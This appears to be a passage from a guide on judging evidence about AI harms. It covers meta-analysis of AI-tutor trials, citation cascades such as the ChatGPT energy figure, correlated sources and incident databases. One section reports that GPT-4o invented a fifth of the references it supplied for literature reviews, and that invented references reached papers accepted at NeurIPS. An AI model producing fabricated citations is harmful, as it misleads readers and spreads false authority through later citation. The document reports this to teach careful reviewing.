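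Breaking a count down by type of study also helps. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 15 articles on cognitive overreliance, the harm of handing too much thinking to a chatbot. Four used interviews, five were correlational and three were experiments. The reviewers conclude that the research together "suggests a causal link" between this kind of use and weaker cognitive performance, though they consider the evidence on critical thinking contradictory. Nearly all of the support for a causal link comes from the three experiments, because it is hard to tell from interviews and correlations whether chatbots weaken students' thinking or weaker students rely more on chatbots. The review also included only articles that focus on harms, so the share that report harm cannot show how often research in general finds it.

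*Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, a review of how AI affects language learners' ability to monitor their own thinking, handles its count better. Positive findings far outnumber negative ones, but more than half of the positive findings come from studies that did not compare learners with and without AI. Among the 16 studies since ChatGPT's release that made some such comparison, 13 were positive, two were mixed and one was negative. A sign test on 13 against one gives P ≈ 0.002, but the review rightly treats the question as unresolved, because only one study measured the outcome where harm would be expected if learners let a chatbot think for them, and the system in that study was not generative.

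## Estimating the size of an effect when studies differ

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A good meta-analysis also estimates how much the effect varies between settings, which can matter more for a decision than the average. For example, an AI tutor that raises test scores on average may still lower them at the next school that uses it.

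### How a meta-analysis works

The reviewer first takes one effect size from each study, which already involves choices. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested an AI tutor in Tennessee middle schools. The tutor's estimated effect in the second year was 0.084 standard deviations using the spread of scores among all students in the schools, and 0.116 using the spread in the control group. The control students all came from remedial classes, so their scores were more alike. Either figure is defensible, but a reviewer who mixes the two methods across studies will create false differences between them.

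Suppose that six trials, all invented, compare students who have an AI tutor with students who do not.

| Trial | Effect (*y*) | Standard error (*s*) | Weight if all share one true effect | Weight if true effects vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.1 | 100 | 16.6 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.1 | 100 | 16.6 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.1 | 100 | 16.6 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.2 | 25 | 11.1 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.2 | 25 | 11.1 |
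| F | 0.50 | 0.2 | 25 | 11.1 |

Haghnejad and Farahati (2024), in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research*, describe two models. The fixed-effect model assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect. Each trial's weight is the inverse of its variance, *w* = 1/*s*², and the pooled mean is

Σ*wy* / Σ*w* = 120 / 375 = 0.32

To check the assumption, the reviewer measures how far the trials lie from this mean:

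*Q* = Σ*w*(*y* − 0.32)² = 19.6

If only chance separated the *k* trials, *Q* would average *k* − 1, which is 5 here. The excess gives an estimate of the between-study variance, τ²:

τ² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ*w* − Σ*w*²/Σ*w*) = 14.6 / 290 = 0.050

(If the result is negative, the reviewer sets τ² to zero.) The square root, τ = 0.22, is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings.

The random-effects model adds this variance to each trial's own, so the weights become 1/(*s*² + τ²). Trial A's weight falls from four times trial D's to 1.5 times, because even a precise trial measures the effect in just one setting. The new mean is 0.34, with a standard error of 1/√Σ*w* = 0.11 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.56. Haghnejad and Farahati warn that this interval is often too narrow when there are few studies. A common correction widens it to between 0.08 and 0.60, which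 is still above zero.

The confidence interval is about the average effect. A school that is considering the tutor needs a prediction interval, which gives the range where the true effect in a new setting would probably fall:

mean ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²) = 0.34 ± 2.78 × √(0.050 + 0.012)

Here SE is the standard error of the mean, and *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. The interval runs from −0.35 to 1.03, so the tutor could do serious harm or a great deal of good in the next school. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the chance of harm in that school is about 12%.

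More trials would make the estimate of the average more precise, but they would not reduce the differences between settings. With unlimited trials and the same mean and τ, the prediction interval would still run from about −0.10 to 0.78. The interval also applies only if the new school can be treated as drawn from the same population as the schools already studied.

### Three trials of AI tutors

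Three randomized trials from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether AI tutors help students learn. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* found a gain in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low found a small gain in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found a loss at the University of Maryland.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
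|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes, grades 7 and 8 | Pupils in remedial mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in many subjects |
| What they got | Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks, in pairs, with the teacher leading | Khan Academy practice with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, over two school years | Optional access to a study assistant based on GPT-4o, for one semester |
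| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial teaching, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Use | 69% reached the requested 12 hours | The median student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Outcome | Mathematics test from an outside organization | The district's standard mathematics test | Final course grade |
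| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 per school year | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 in all courses |

The Sierra Leone trial tested a chatbot together with a way of teaching. Teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a class discussion afterwards, and Google and Fab AI stress that the teachers' work was as essential as the technology. Google was testing its own product, but the organization that wrote and scored the tests did not know which classes had used it. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the gain could be very small. Stronger students gained more. If that relationship follows a straight line, students about 1.3 standard deviations below average gained nothing.

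In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used mathematics software in their control classes, so the trial did not compare an AI tutor with ordinary teaching alone. It also tested the tutor together with Khan Academy exercises, so it cannot separate their effects. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gain per hour of practice was close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI, although those estimates did not come from a randomized comparison. The median student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, which may explain why the tutor seems to have added little.

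The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, argues that a tool hardly anyone used should have had an effect near zero. If the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations came from the 15% who used the assistant, each of them would have lost about 0.29 / 0.15 = 1.9 standard deviations. That is not believable, because it would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Access might have harmed non-users too, for example by encouraging them to turn to other chatbots, but chance is also a plausible explanation. Only 15 instructors had the assistant, and a few strict markers among them could have lowered the average grade.

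Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, quotes the university's provost, a co-author of the study: "We don’t have clear findings from the study." The trial is a good reason to delay offering the assistant to everyone, as the university has done, but it is weak evidence that using an AI tutor harms learning.

### Why neither a tally nor an average settles the matter

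A tally counts two trials in favor of AI tutors and one against. It gives equal weight to a teacher-led course in Sierra Leone and an unused chatbot in Maryland, as if both tested the same question. If the tally includes only significant results, whether the Tennessee trial counts depends on which figure the reviewer picks, because the effect is significant at the 5% level for the second year but not for both years combined.

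We can also try to average the three. For Maryland I[...]

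## How repeated citation makes one source look like many

The formulas for pooling studies assume that each study has its own data. If a reviewer enters one trial twice by mistake, its weight doubles and the confidence interval narrows, although no new data have been added. Few reviewers would count two copies of the same article, but it is much easier to count a claim more than once when a newspaper story, a consultancy report and three journal articles all took it from the same source.

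A citation cascade is the spread of a claim through sources that cite one another and add no new data. In a replication, researchers collect new data to test the same claim. If the original study happened to draw an unusual sample, a replication will probably reveal it, but another citation cannot. A second team that reanalyses the original data may catch a coding error or a poor statistical model, but if the original survey reached the wrong people, the new results will be wrong in the same way.

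It can be hard to tell when articles share data. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* maps the research on whether swimming pools cause childhood asthma. Two of the early articles, from 2002 and 2003, have a study in common, and five of the six most cited authors worked in one research group. Someone who counted articles or authors would overestimate how many separate groups had found the link.

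### Greenberg's map of one belief

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined a belief about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. The belief was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures those fibres. At least 200 journal articles had called this likely or established. Greenberg collected 242 papers that addressed the belief and the 675 citations they made about it, then mapped which paper cited which.

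A citation path is any chain of citations that leads from one paper to another, and 220,553 paths supported the belief. A count that large can come from little evidence, because paths multiply quickly as papers cite each other. If ten papers appear one after another and each cites all the earlier ones, there are 45 citations and 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 paths, even if only the first paper has any data.

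Greenberg describes three ways in which citation distorted the evidence.

Citations were biased towards papers that supported the belief. Of the 214 citations to the main experimental papers, 94% went to four papers with supportive data and 6% went to six papers with critical data. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of these patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in tissue samples that typically contain thousands. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. That laboratory had also written two of the critical papers, so authors seem to have been avoiding the critical findings rather than particular researchers.

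Citations to papers without data amplified support for the belief. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95% of citation paths, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold. The critical view ended up with 21 citations and 28 paths, although nobody had refuted its data.

Authors invented facts through citation alone. One experimental paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations for this point, nine led to papers that did not discuss the timing. In another case, researchers found none of the relevant proteins in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this as confirmation. Further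 citations extended those three into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

Greenberg also simulated what would have happened if every author who cited supportive evidence had cited the equivalent critical evidence available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities in the network. This is good evidence that the belief looked settled because of selective citation, not because the critical papers were weak.

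Greenberg did not test whether the belief is true. He chose a single belief, so his study also cannot show how common such distortions are. Other researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. These studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

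In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two much larger literatures. They traced the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of its fresh water through 3,693 documents. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these numbers contained supporting data. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths led to documents that gave no source or did not contain the number.

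Puy and colleagues also checked the numbers against the available data, which Greenberg had not done. In their simulations, irrigation's share of wheat and maize ranged from 18% to 50%, and was below 40% in four out of five. Its share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, and was between 70% and 85% in most simulations. The 40% figure for grain is therefore probably too high, while the 70% figure for water withdrawals is plausible, if a little low. A poorly cited number is less trustworthy, but it may still be correct.

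### Why sensible people join a cascade

Cascades can form without careless or dishonest authors, although such authors would explain some of these distortions. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people who reason perfectly can end up in an informational cascade, where it is rational for each person to copy those who went before, whatever their own information suggests.

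Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether an AI product is harmful. (The names come from a later survey of the theory, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*.) Before anyone sees any evidence, the product is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Each person has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

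1. Ann has only her own evidence, so she follows it. Say that she calls the product harmful.
2. Bob can infer what Ann's evidence was. If his own agrees, he also says "harmful". If it points the other way, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If Ann and Bob both said "harmful", Carol does too, even if her own evidence says "harmless".

Carol's choice follows from the likelihood ratios. Ann's verdict has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. Bob's verdict is weaker evidence because he may have tossed a coin. He agrees with Ann 85% of the time if the product is harmful and 65% of the time if it is harmless, so his ratio is 0.85 / 0.65 = 1.31. Together, the two verdicts multiply the odds of harm by 3.05. Carol's contrary evidence multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43, which leaves a combined ratio of 1.31, so the product is still more likely harmful than not.

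Carol is right to follow the others, but her verdict adds no information, since she would have given it whatever her own evidence showed. The next person therefore faces the same choice and makes the same decision. After a hundred people have called the product harmful, their verdicts together are still worth only the 3.05 that Ann and Bob provided.

The cascade can easily be wrong. With evidence that is right 70% of the time, each pair of people starts a correct cascade with probability 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.195, and otherwise the process begins again. The chance of ending in the wrong cascade is

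0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 0.25

A person alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so the whole crowd does only slightly better. If a hundred people had pooled their evidence instead, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000.

In the model, people fix this by revealing their evidence along with their conclusions. An analyst who writes "we agree with earlier reports that this is a serious risk" adds very little, but one who also publishes an audit that found nothing gives later readers evidence they can use.

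Greenberg suggests that the amyloid belief may have been an information cascade, but the model fits citation only loosely. Carol has evidence and sets it aside, whereas an author who copies a statistic into an introduction has often never looked for any. Greenberg also notes that many authors may not have known about the data against the belief. In the model, cascades are fragile because a little new public information can overturn them. Citation cascades may last longer, since contrary data that nobody cites cannot overturn them.

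### The effective number of sources

Sources can share errors without citing one another. Two surveys may use the same panel of respondents, or two forecasters may read the same newspaper. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who base their advice on the same dataset.

Suppose that *n* sources each estimate the same quantity with variance σ², and that the errors of any two sources have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

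(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Independent sources have *r* = 0, which leaves the familiar σ² / *n*. To find how many independent sources would be equally precise, we set this variance equal to σ² / *m* and solve for *m*:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 20 sources with a correlation of 0.5, *m* = 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9, so they count as about two independent sources.

| Number of sources | Effective number, *r* = 0.1 | Effective number, *r* = 0.5 | Effective number, *r* = 0.9 |
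|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between sources is *r*, their effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, however many a reviewer adds. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". At a correlation of 1, many sources are no more accurate than one, as *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) points out for experts who duplicate one another.

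Even a moderate correlation between advisers makes it much more likely that they will all be wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 in the scores that determine whether each adviser is right, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, on about one in 67. The simulation did not test real AI systems, but it is relevant to anyone who checks a claim by asking several chatbots, because the chatbots may have learned the claim from the same web pages.

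The correlation in the formula is between the sources' errors, not their conclusions. Ten good thermometers agree because they all measure the same temperature, so their agreement is no reason to discount them. Reviewers rarely know how correlated the errors are, so they should try several values and check whether the conclusion changes.

If a reviewer can see which sources are copies, removing them is much better than discounting every source. Suppose that 12 of 20 sources repeat one survey and the other eight have independent data of the same quality. Averaging all 20 counts the survey 12 times, and the variance of the result is (12² + 8) / 20² = 0.38 times that of a single source, about the same as averaging 2.6 independent sources. If the reviewer counts the survey only once, the average is as good as nine independent sources.

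### Reviews that share studies

Reviews of the same topic often include the same studies, which matters to anyone writing an overview (a review of reviews). The corrected covered area measures this overlap. The reviewer makes a table with a row for each study and a column for each review, and marks which reviews include which studies. With *N* marks, *u* different studies and *c* reviews, the formula is

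(*N* − *u*) / (*u* × *c* − *u*)

The numerator counts the repeat appearances, and the denominator is the largest possible number of them. *Repurposing landscape of N-acetylcysteine* gives the example of three reviews that all include the same ten studies, for which the result is (30 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 100%. If no study appears twice, the result is zero.

Now take three invented reviews of AI tutors.

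| Review | Studies included |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
| C | 4, 8, 9, 10 |

The reviews' lists have 16 entries in total but only ten different studies, so the corrected covered area is (16 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 30%. Anything above 15% is very high overlap by the usual cut-offs, which *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity* credits to a 2014 paper by Pieper and colleagues.

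The overlap between each pair is more useful than the overall figure. It is (12 − 7) / (14 − 7) = 71% for A and B, but only 11% for C with either of the others. If A and B both find that tutors help, that is hardly more than one finding, but the case is considerably stronger if C agrees.

*Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* (Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting both the overall figure and the figure for each pair. It also warns that the cut-offs are arbitrary and that the result depends on how the reviewer builds the table. In our example, suppose that studies 8, 9 and 10 appeared after reviews A and B were finished. Neither review could have included them, so we should subtract six impossible marks from the denominator, which raises the overlap from 30% to 6 / 14, or 43%. In seven real overviews, such choices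 changed the overall figure by 1.2 to 13.5 percentage points.

Many authors do not check at all. Of the 193 health overviews that Bracchiglione and colleagues examined, 44% never mention overlap.

### Ten times the energy of a Google search

Many articles about AI and the environment state that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search, or about 3 watt-hours (Wh). Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, traced the claim to two sources. One was a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a large language model "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". The other was a 2009 Google blog post that put the energy use of an average search at 0.3 Wh. Multiplying 0.3 Wh by ten gives 3 Wh, a figure that appeared in a journal article in October 2023.

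Hennessy was talking about cost, had no connection with OpenAI and said "likely". By the time newspapers reported the claim, it was about ChatGPT's energy use and often omitted "likely". Greenberg would call this "invention". Luccioni and colleagues add that the search figure was 16 years old and was for a technology Google no longer uses.

They then read 100 news articles that came up in a search for ChatGPT's energy consumption. Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with Google, and only 5 urged caution or more transparency. A reader who found the claim in 53 articles might think it well established.

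The figure's origin is slightly better supported than this account suggests. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same journal article, by Alex de Vries, as a model based on hardware specifications and typical use. De Vries in fact gives both the multiplication based on Hennessy's remark and an outside estimate of at most 2.9 Wh, based on the hardware ChatGPT was thought to need. The second calculation does not depend on the remark, so the figure had two weak sources of support instead of one.

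Later estimates are mostly about a tenth as large. They include Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, a statement by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman that Willison (2025) quotes, and Google's own measurement. Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026) adds a model published in the journal *Joule*. Electronics Media's *AI’s Power Demand* reports a much higher estimate from the University of Rhode Island for a newer AI model.

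| Estimate | Energy per query | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 0.3 Wh | A typical query to GPT-4o, from a model |
| Altman, quoted by Willison | 0.34 Wh | The average ChatGPT query, with no method given |
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | The median text prompt to Google's Gemini in May 2025, measured |
| *Joule* model, relayed by Global Footprint Network | 0.31 Wh | The median of a model whose middle half runs from 0.16 to 0.60 |
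| University of Rhode Island, relayed by Electronics Media | About 18.9 Wh | The average medium-length prompt to GPT-5, estimated |

The first four figures agree closely and do not seem to be copied from one another, but they measure different things. A median is not raised by the few very long queries that raise an average, and Altman did not say what he had included. Such choices can matter a great deal: Google's figure falls from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh if it leaves out idle machines and other overheads, as some earlier studies did. The agreement is therefore partly luck, although all four figures make 3 Wh look too high for an ordinary text query in 2025.

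The old figure may have been reasonable when it first appeared. Google reports that its median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Epoch AI attributes the gap between its estimate and the older one partly to better models and hardware, and partly to the older one assuming too much text per query. AI changes fast enough that a repeated number can become wrong within a year or two.

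Electronics Media credits the 0.3 Wh search figure to the Electric Power Research Institute, but Luccioni and colleagues list a report by that institute among those that repeat the comparison. The institute is probably repeating Google's 2009 number, so a reviewer should not count it as a second source.

Favorable claims about AI spread in the same way. Luccioni and colleagues also examined the claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 10%. The claim appears in a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and again in a 2023 report that Google commissioned from the same firm. The only basis the firm gives is its experience with clients, and it provides no calculation that scales results from client projects up to the whole world.

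### A blog post and a survey

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, describe how quickly a source can gain authority. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI incidents, said in a blog post that fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues, who include the database's founder, call the post informal and see the episode as a sign of how much people want such findings.

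A reviewer who found both would have a newspaper report and a "study" that seem to confirm each other, although one is about the other. The database adds another risk because its editors build it largely from news. An article based on its records could lead to new reports, which someone then submits to the database. Anyone analyzing the incident data also has to account for this, since coverage of a trend can make the trend seem to grow.

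The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI comes from a 2022 survey, but it has lost important details. The research group AI Impacts wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) responded. A random subset of about 160 people answered the question behind the claim, which asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so half of them, or around 80 people, gave 10% or more.

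Another subset answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, and their median was 5%. A broader outcome cannot be less likely than a narrower one it includes, so chance or the wording must have affected the answers. A brief that quotes only the 10% figure leaves out the lower of two inconsistent results.

Much of the same team did collect new data in a larger 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. This replication makes it less likely that the first result came from an odd sample of 160 people. The two surveys still share question wording and a similar way of recruiting people, so their errors are somewhat correlated. Both measure what researchers believe, and articles quoting them add no evidence that extinction is more likely.

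### References that do not exist

Language models can also add references to works that don't exist. In a 2025 experiment, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Of the 176 references it supplied, 35 (20%) were invented, and 45% of the real ones contained errors. The invented share was 6% for depression but 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has been studied much less. Newer models that search the web probably invent fewer references, but the higher rate on a less-studied topic is worrying for anyone reviewing AI harms, many of which also have small literatures.

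Some of these references get past expert reviewers. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, reported finding about 100 invented references in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those 51 papers are about 1% of the total, and the invented references are a far smaller share of all the references. The company has an interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a listed paper exists.

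An invented reference does the most damage when a second author copies it without looking it up. Two apparently unrelated papers then cite the same work, which makes it look real.

### How to trace a claim

A reviewer can find most cascades with the following procedure. It takes time, so it makes sense to start with the few claims the conclusion depends on.

1. Write down the exact claim, including the number, the unit, the population and the date. "AI uses a lot of energy" cannot be traced, but "a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh" can.
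2. Open each source and find the passage. If it cites another work, open that as well, and continue until you reach data or the trail ends.
3. Record what is at the end of each trail. Puy and colleagues distinguish documents that produce data, documents that state the claim without a source, documents that do not contain the claim and documents they could not obtain.
4. Compare the wording at each step. Look for a lost "may" or "up to", a change of unit and a result about one group that has become a result about everyone.
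5. Group the sources by origin. Put papers that use the same dataset together, and note which groups share authors, methods or funding.
6. Search separately for data that contradict the claim. Following references backwards will rarely find these, because authors who repeat a claim tend not to cite them.
7. Report the number of origins, and say what each one measured.

For the energy claim, a brief could say, "Of 100 news articles, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure, either directly or as a comparison with Google. The figure is based on a remark about costs combined with a 2009 blog post, and on one early estimate from hardware. Most estimates for ordinary text queries in 2025 are near 0.3 Wh." This is slightly longer than "many sources report", but it lets readers judge the evidence.

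Step 6 matters most and is the easiest to skip. In Greenberg's network, a reviewer who traced the citations carefully would usually have reached real experiments with supportive results. Only a new search for experiments on patients' muscle tissue would have reliably found the six critical papers.

### When it is enough to cite a review

Few authors have time to do this for every sentence, and doing so would be wasteful. Greenberg accepts that many repeated claims rest on sound data, and that authors often repeat them because they reasonably trust their colleagues' published judgment. Someone writing about AI in schools should not have to reread every trial of tutoring software. Overviews can also show where reviews disagree and why, as Bracchiglione and colleagues argue.

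Greenberg suggests that authors could avoid amplification by citing only papers with original data. This would shorten the citation paths but not remove the bias, because authors could still pick the experiments they liked. Animal and cell studies cited the experimental papers 32 times, and 31 of those citations went to the four supportive papers. A systematic review with a published search strategy would have been a better source than those hand-picked experiments, because the reviewers would have had to look for the other six papers.

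Citing reviews is therefore less of a problem than counting them as additional evidence. A good systematic review of 12 trials provides the evidence of 12 trials, or fewer if they share data. The amount of evidence stays the same if 30 reports then cite the review.

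## What incident counts show, and how to turn them into rates

Incident databases avoid one kind of repeated counting, because their editors group all the news stories about an event under a single entry. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database (AIID) contained about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, writes that incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for the first ten months of 2025 already exceeded the 2024 total. Like the surge that CSET reported, this rise could be due to wider use of AI, but it could also be due to greater press coverage.

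### How an event enters the AIID

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules the database's editors follow. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. An editor who receives a report either attaches it to an existing incident or creates a new one. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice becomes a second report on the same incident.

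Editors use a but-for test, under which AI played a part if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, even if the system was not the main cause. A leak of employee data from a company's AI programme fails the test if the cause was a flaw in ordinary access controls. A scam that uses a cloned voice passes, even though the software did what its makers intended.

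Editors can record a near harm as an incident if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. They usually cannot if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. An incident count can therefore include deaths, corrected court filings and scams that a bank clerk stopped in time.

Editors record public allegations without investigating whether they are true. If a company settles a lawsuit without admitting fault, the entry still says "allegedly". Some entries will be wrong about what happened or about AI's role, but editors can reclassify or remove an incident when later reporting undermines it.

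The boundary between one incident and the next is also often unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as one for every family. Editors sometimes record both a disinformation campaign and a single event within it. A study that finds a pattern of harm without identifying specific events counts as an "issue", not an incident. An audit showing that a hiring tool disadvantages thousands of women might therefore add nothing to the incident count, even though a single embarrassing court filing would add one.

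Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to avoid "presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates" unless they have a defensible exposure denominator and an account of coverage bias. Besides the usual bias towards dramatic events, they expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news. Merging two entries for the same company also raises its count without any new event. Their guide describes the database as a map of documented events and public claims. That is more accurate than "the world's standard measure of AI harms", as McGregor, its founder, calls it in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026).

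The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of submissions. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. *Event Registry data* describes a different method, used until November 2024, so a jump in incidents around then may come from the change in method. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the monitor to compare 14 themes by their share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while its number of incidents grows, as when it goes from 20 incidents out of 100 to 30 out of 300 and its share halves.

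### What a change in the count can mean

The expected number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × probability of being recorded

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as miles driven or decisions made. The harm rate is the number of harms per opportunity. Reports here are recorded incidents, with duplicates removed. In this invented example, reports rise from 10 in the first year to 20 in every version of the second.

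| | Uses | Harms per 100,000 uses | Harms | Share recorded | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Year 2, constant rate, more use | 2 million | 10 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Year 2, constant rate, more coverage | 1 million | 10 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Year 2, rising rate | 1 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Year 2, falling rate, much more use | 4 million | 5 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
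| Year 2, steeply rising rate, less coverage | 1 million | 40 | 400 | 5% | 20 |

Chance could also explain the doubling. If the expected number of reports is the same in both years and incidents are independent, 30 reports will split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10 about 10% of the time.

The change in the harm rate is the change in reports divided by the changes in exposure and in the share of harms recorded. Growth of 50% a year for two years multiplies the AIID's count by 2.25. If the share of harms recorded stayed the same, the harm rate rose only if exposure grew less than 2.25-fold. ChatGPT did not exist for most of 2022, so the use of chatbots certainly grew by more than that. Atherton also told Booth that the rise in reports partly reflects greater media scrutiny. The average harm per use may well have fallen, but nobody has a measure of exposure that covers everything from chatbots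 to facial recognition. The number of people harmed could have grown even if each use became safer, and a victim support service would need to plan for that number rather than the rate.

The probability of being recorded is usually the hardest factor to estimate. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an unusually good case from aviation, where a study estimated that US reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Better reporting could therefore raise the count by at most 10%, so if the count doubled, there must have been more flights or more collisions per flight. No comparable estimate exists for AI incidents in general.

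Lawsuits can raise or lower this probability. They create public documents that editors can use, but McGregor argues that they also discourage companies from writing down what went wrong, because plaintiffs could obtain the records. Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were; the self-driving car incidents in the AIID took an average of 170 days to be reported. Analysts can correct for this if they know the usual delay. For example, if editors normally have 60% of a month's incidents after two months, and they have six at that point, the final total will probably be about ten.

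### Self-driving cars in California

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report their collisions within ten days and their autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check how much can be learned from the AIID alone. They sorted each of 85 months into one of six phases, based on the level and recent trend of the count, first using the AIID's incidents and then using the state's collision reports, and compared the results. In order, the phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic harm (a persistently high level), harm that safeguards have reduced, and harm that safeguards have made rare.

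| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199, not significant |
| Months in the same phase | 15.3%, against 9.7% expected by chance |
| Shifts in the level of collisions that also appear in the AIID | 2 of 5 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement:

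κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

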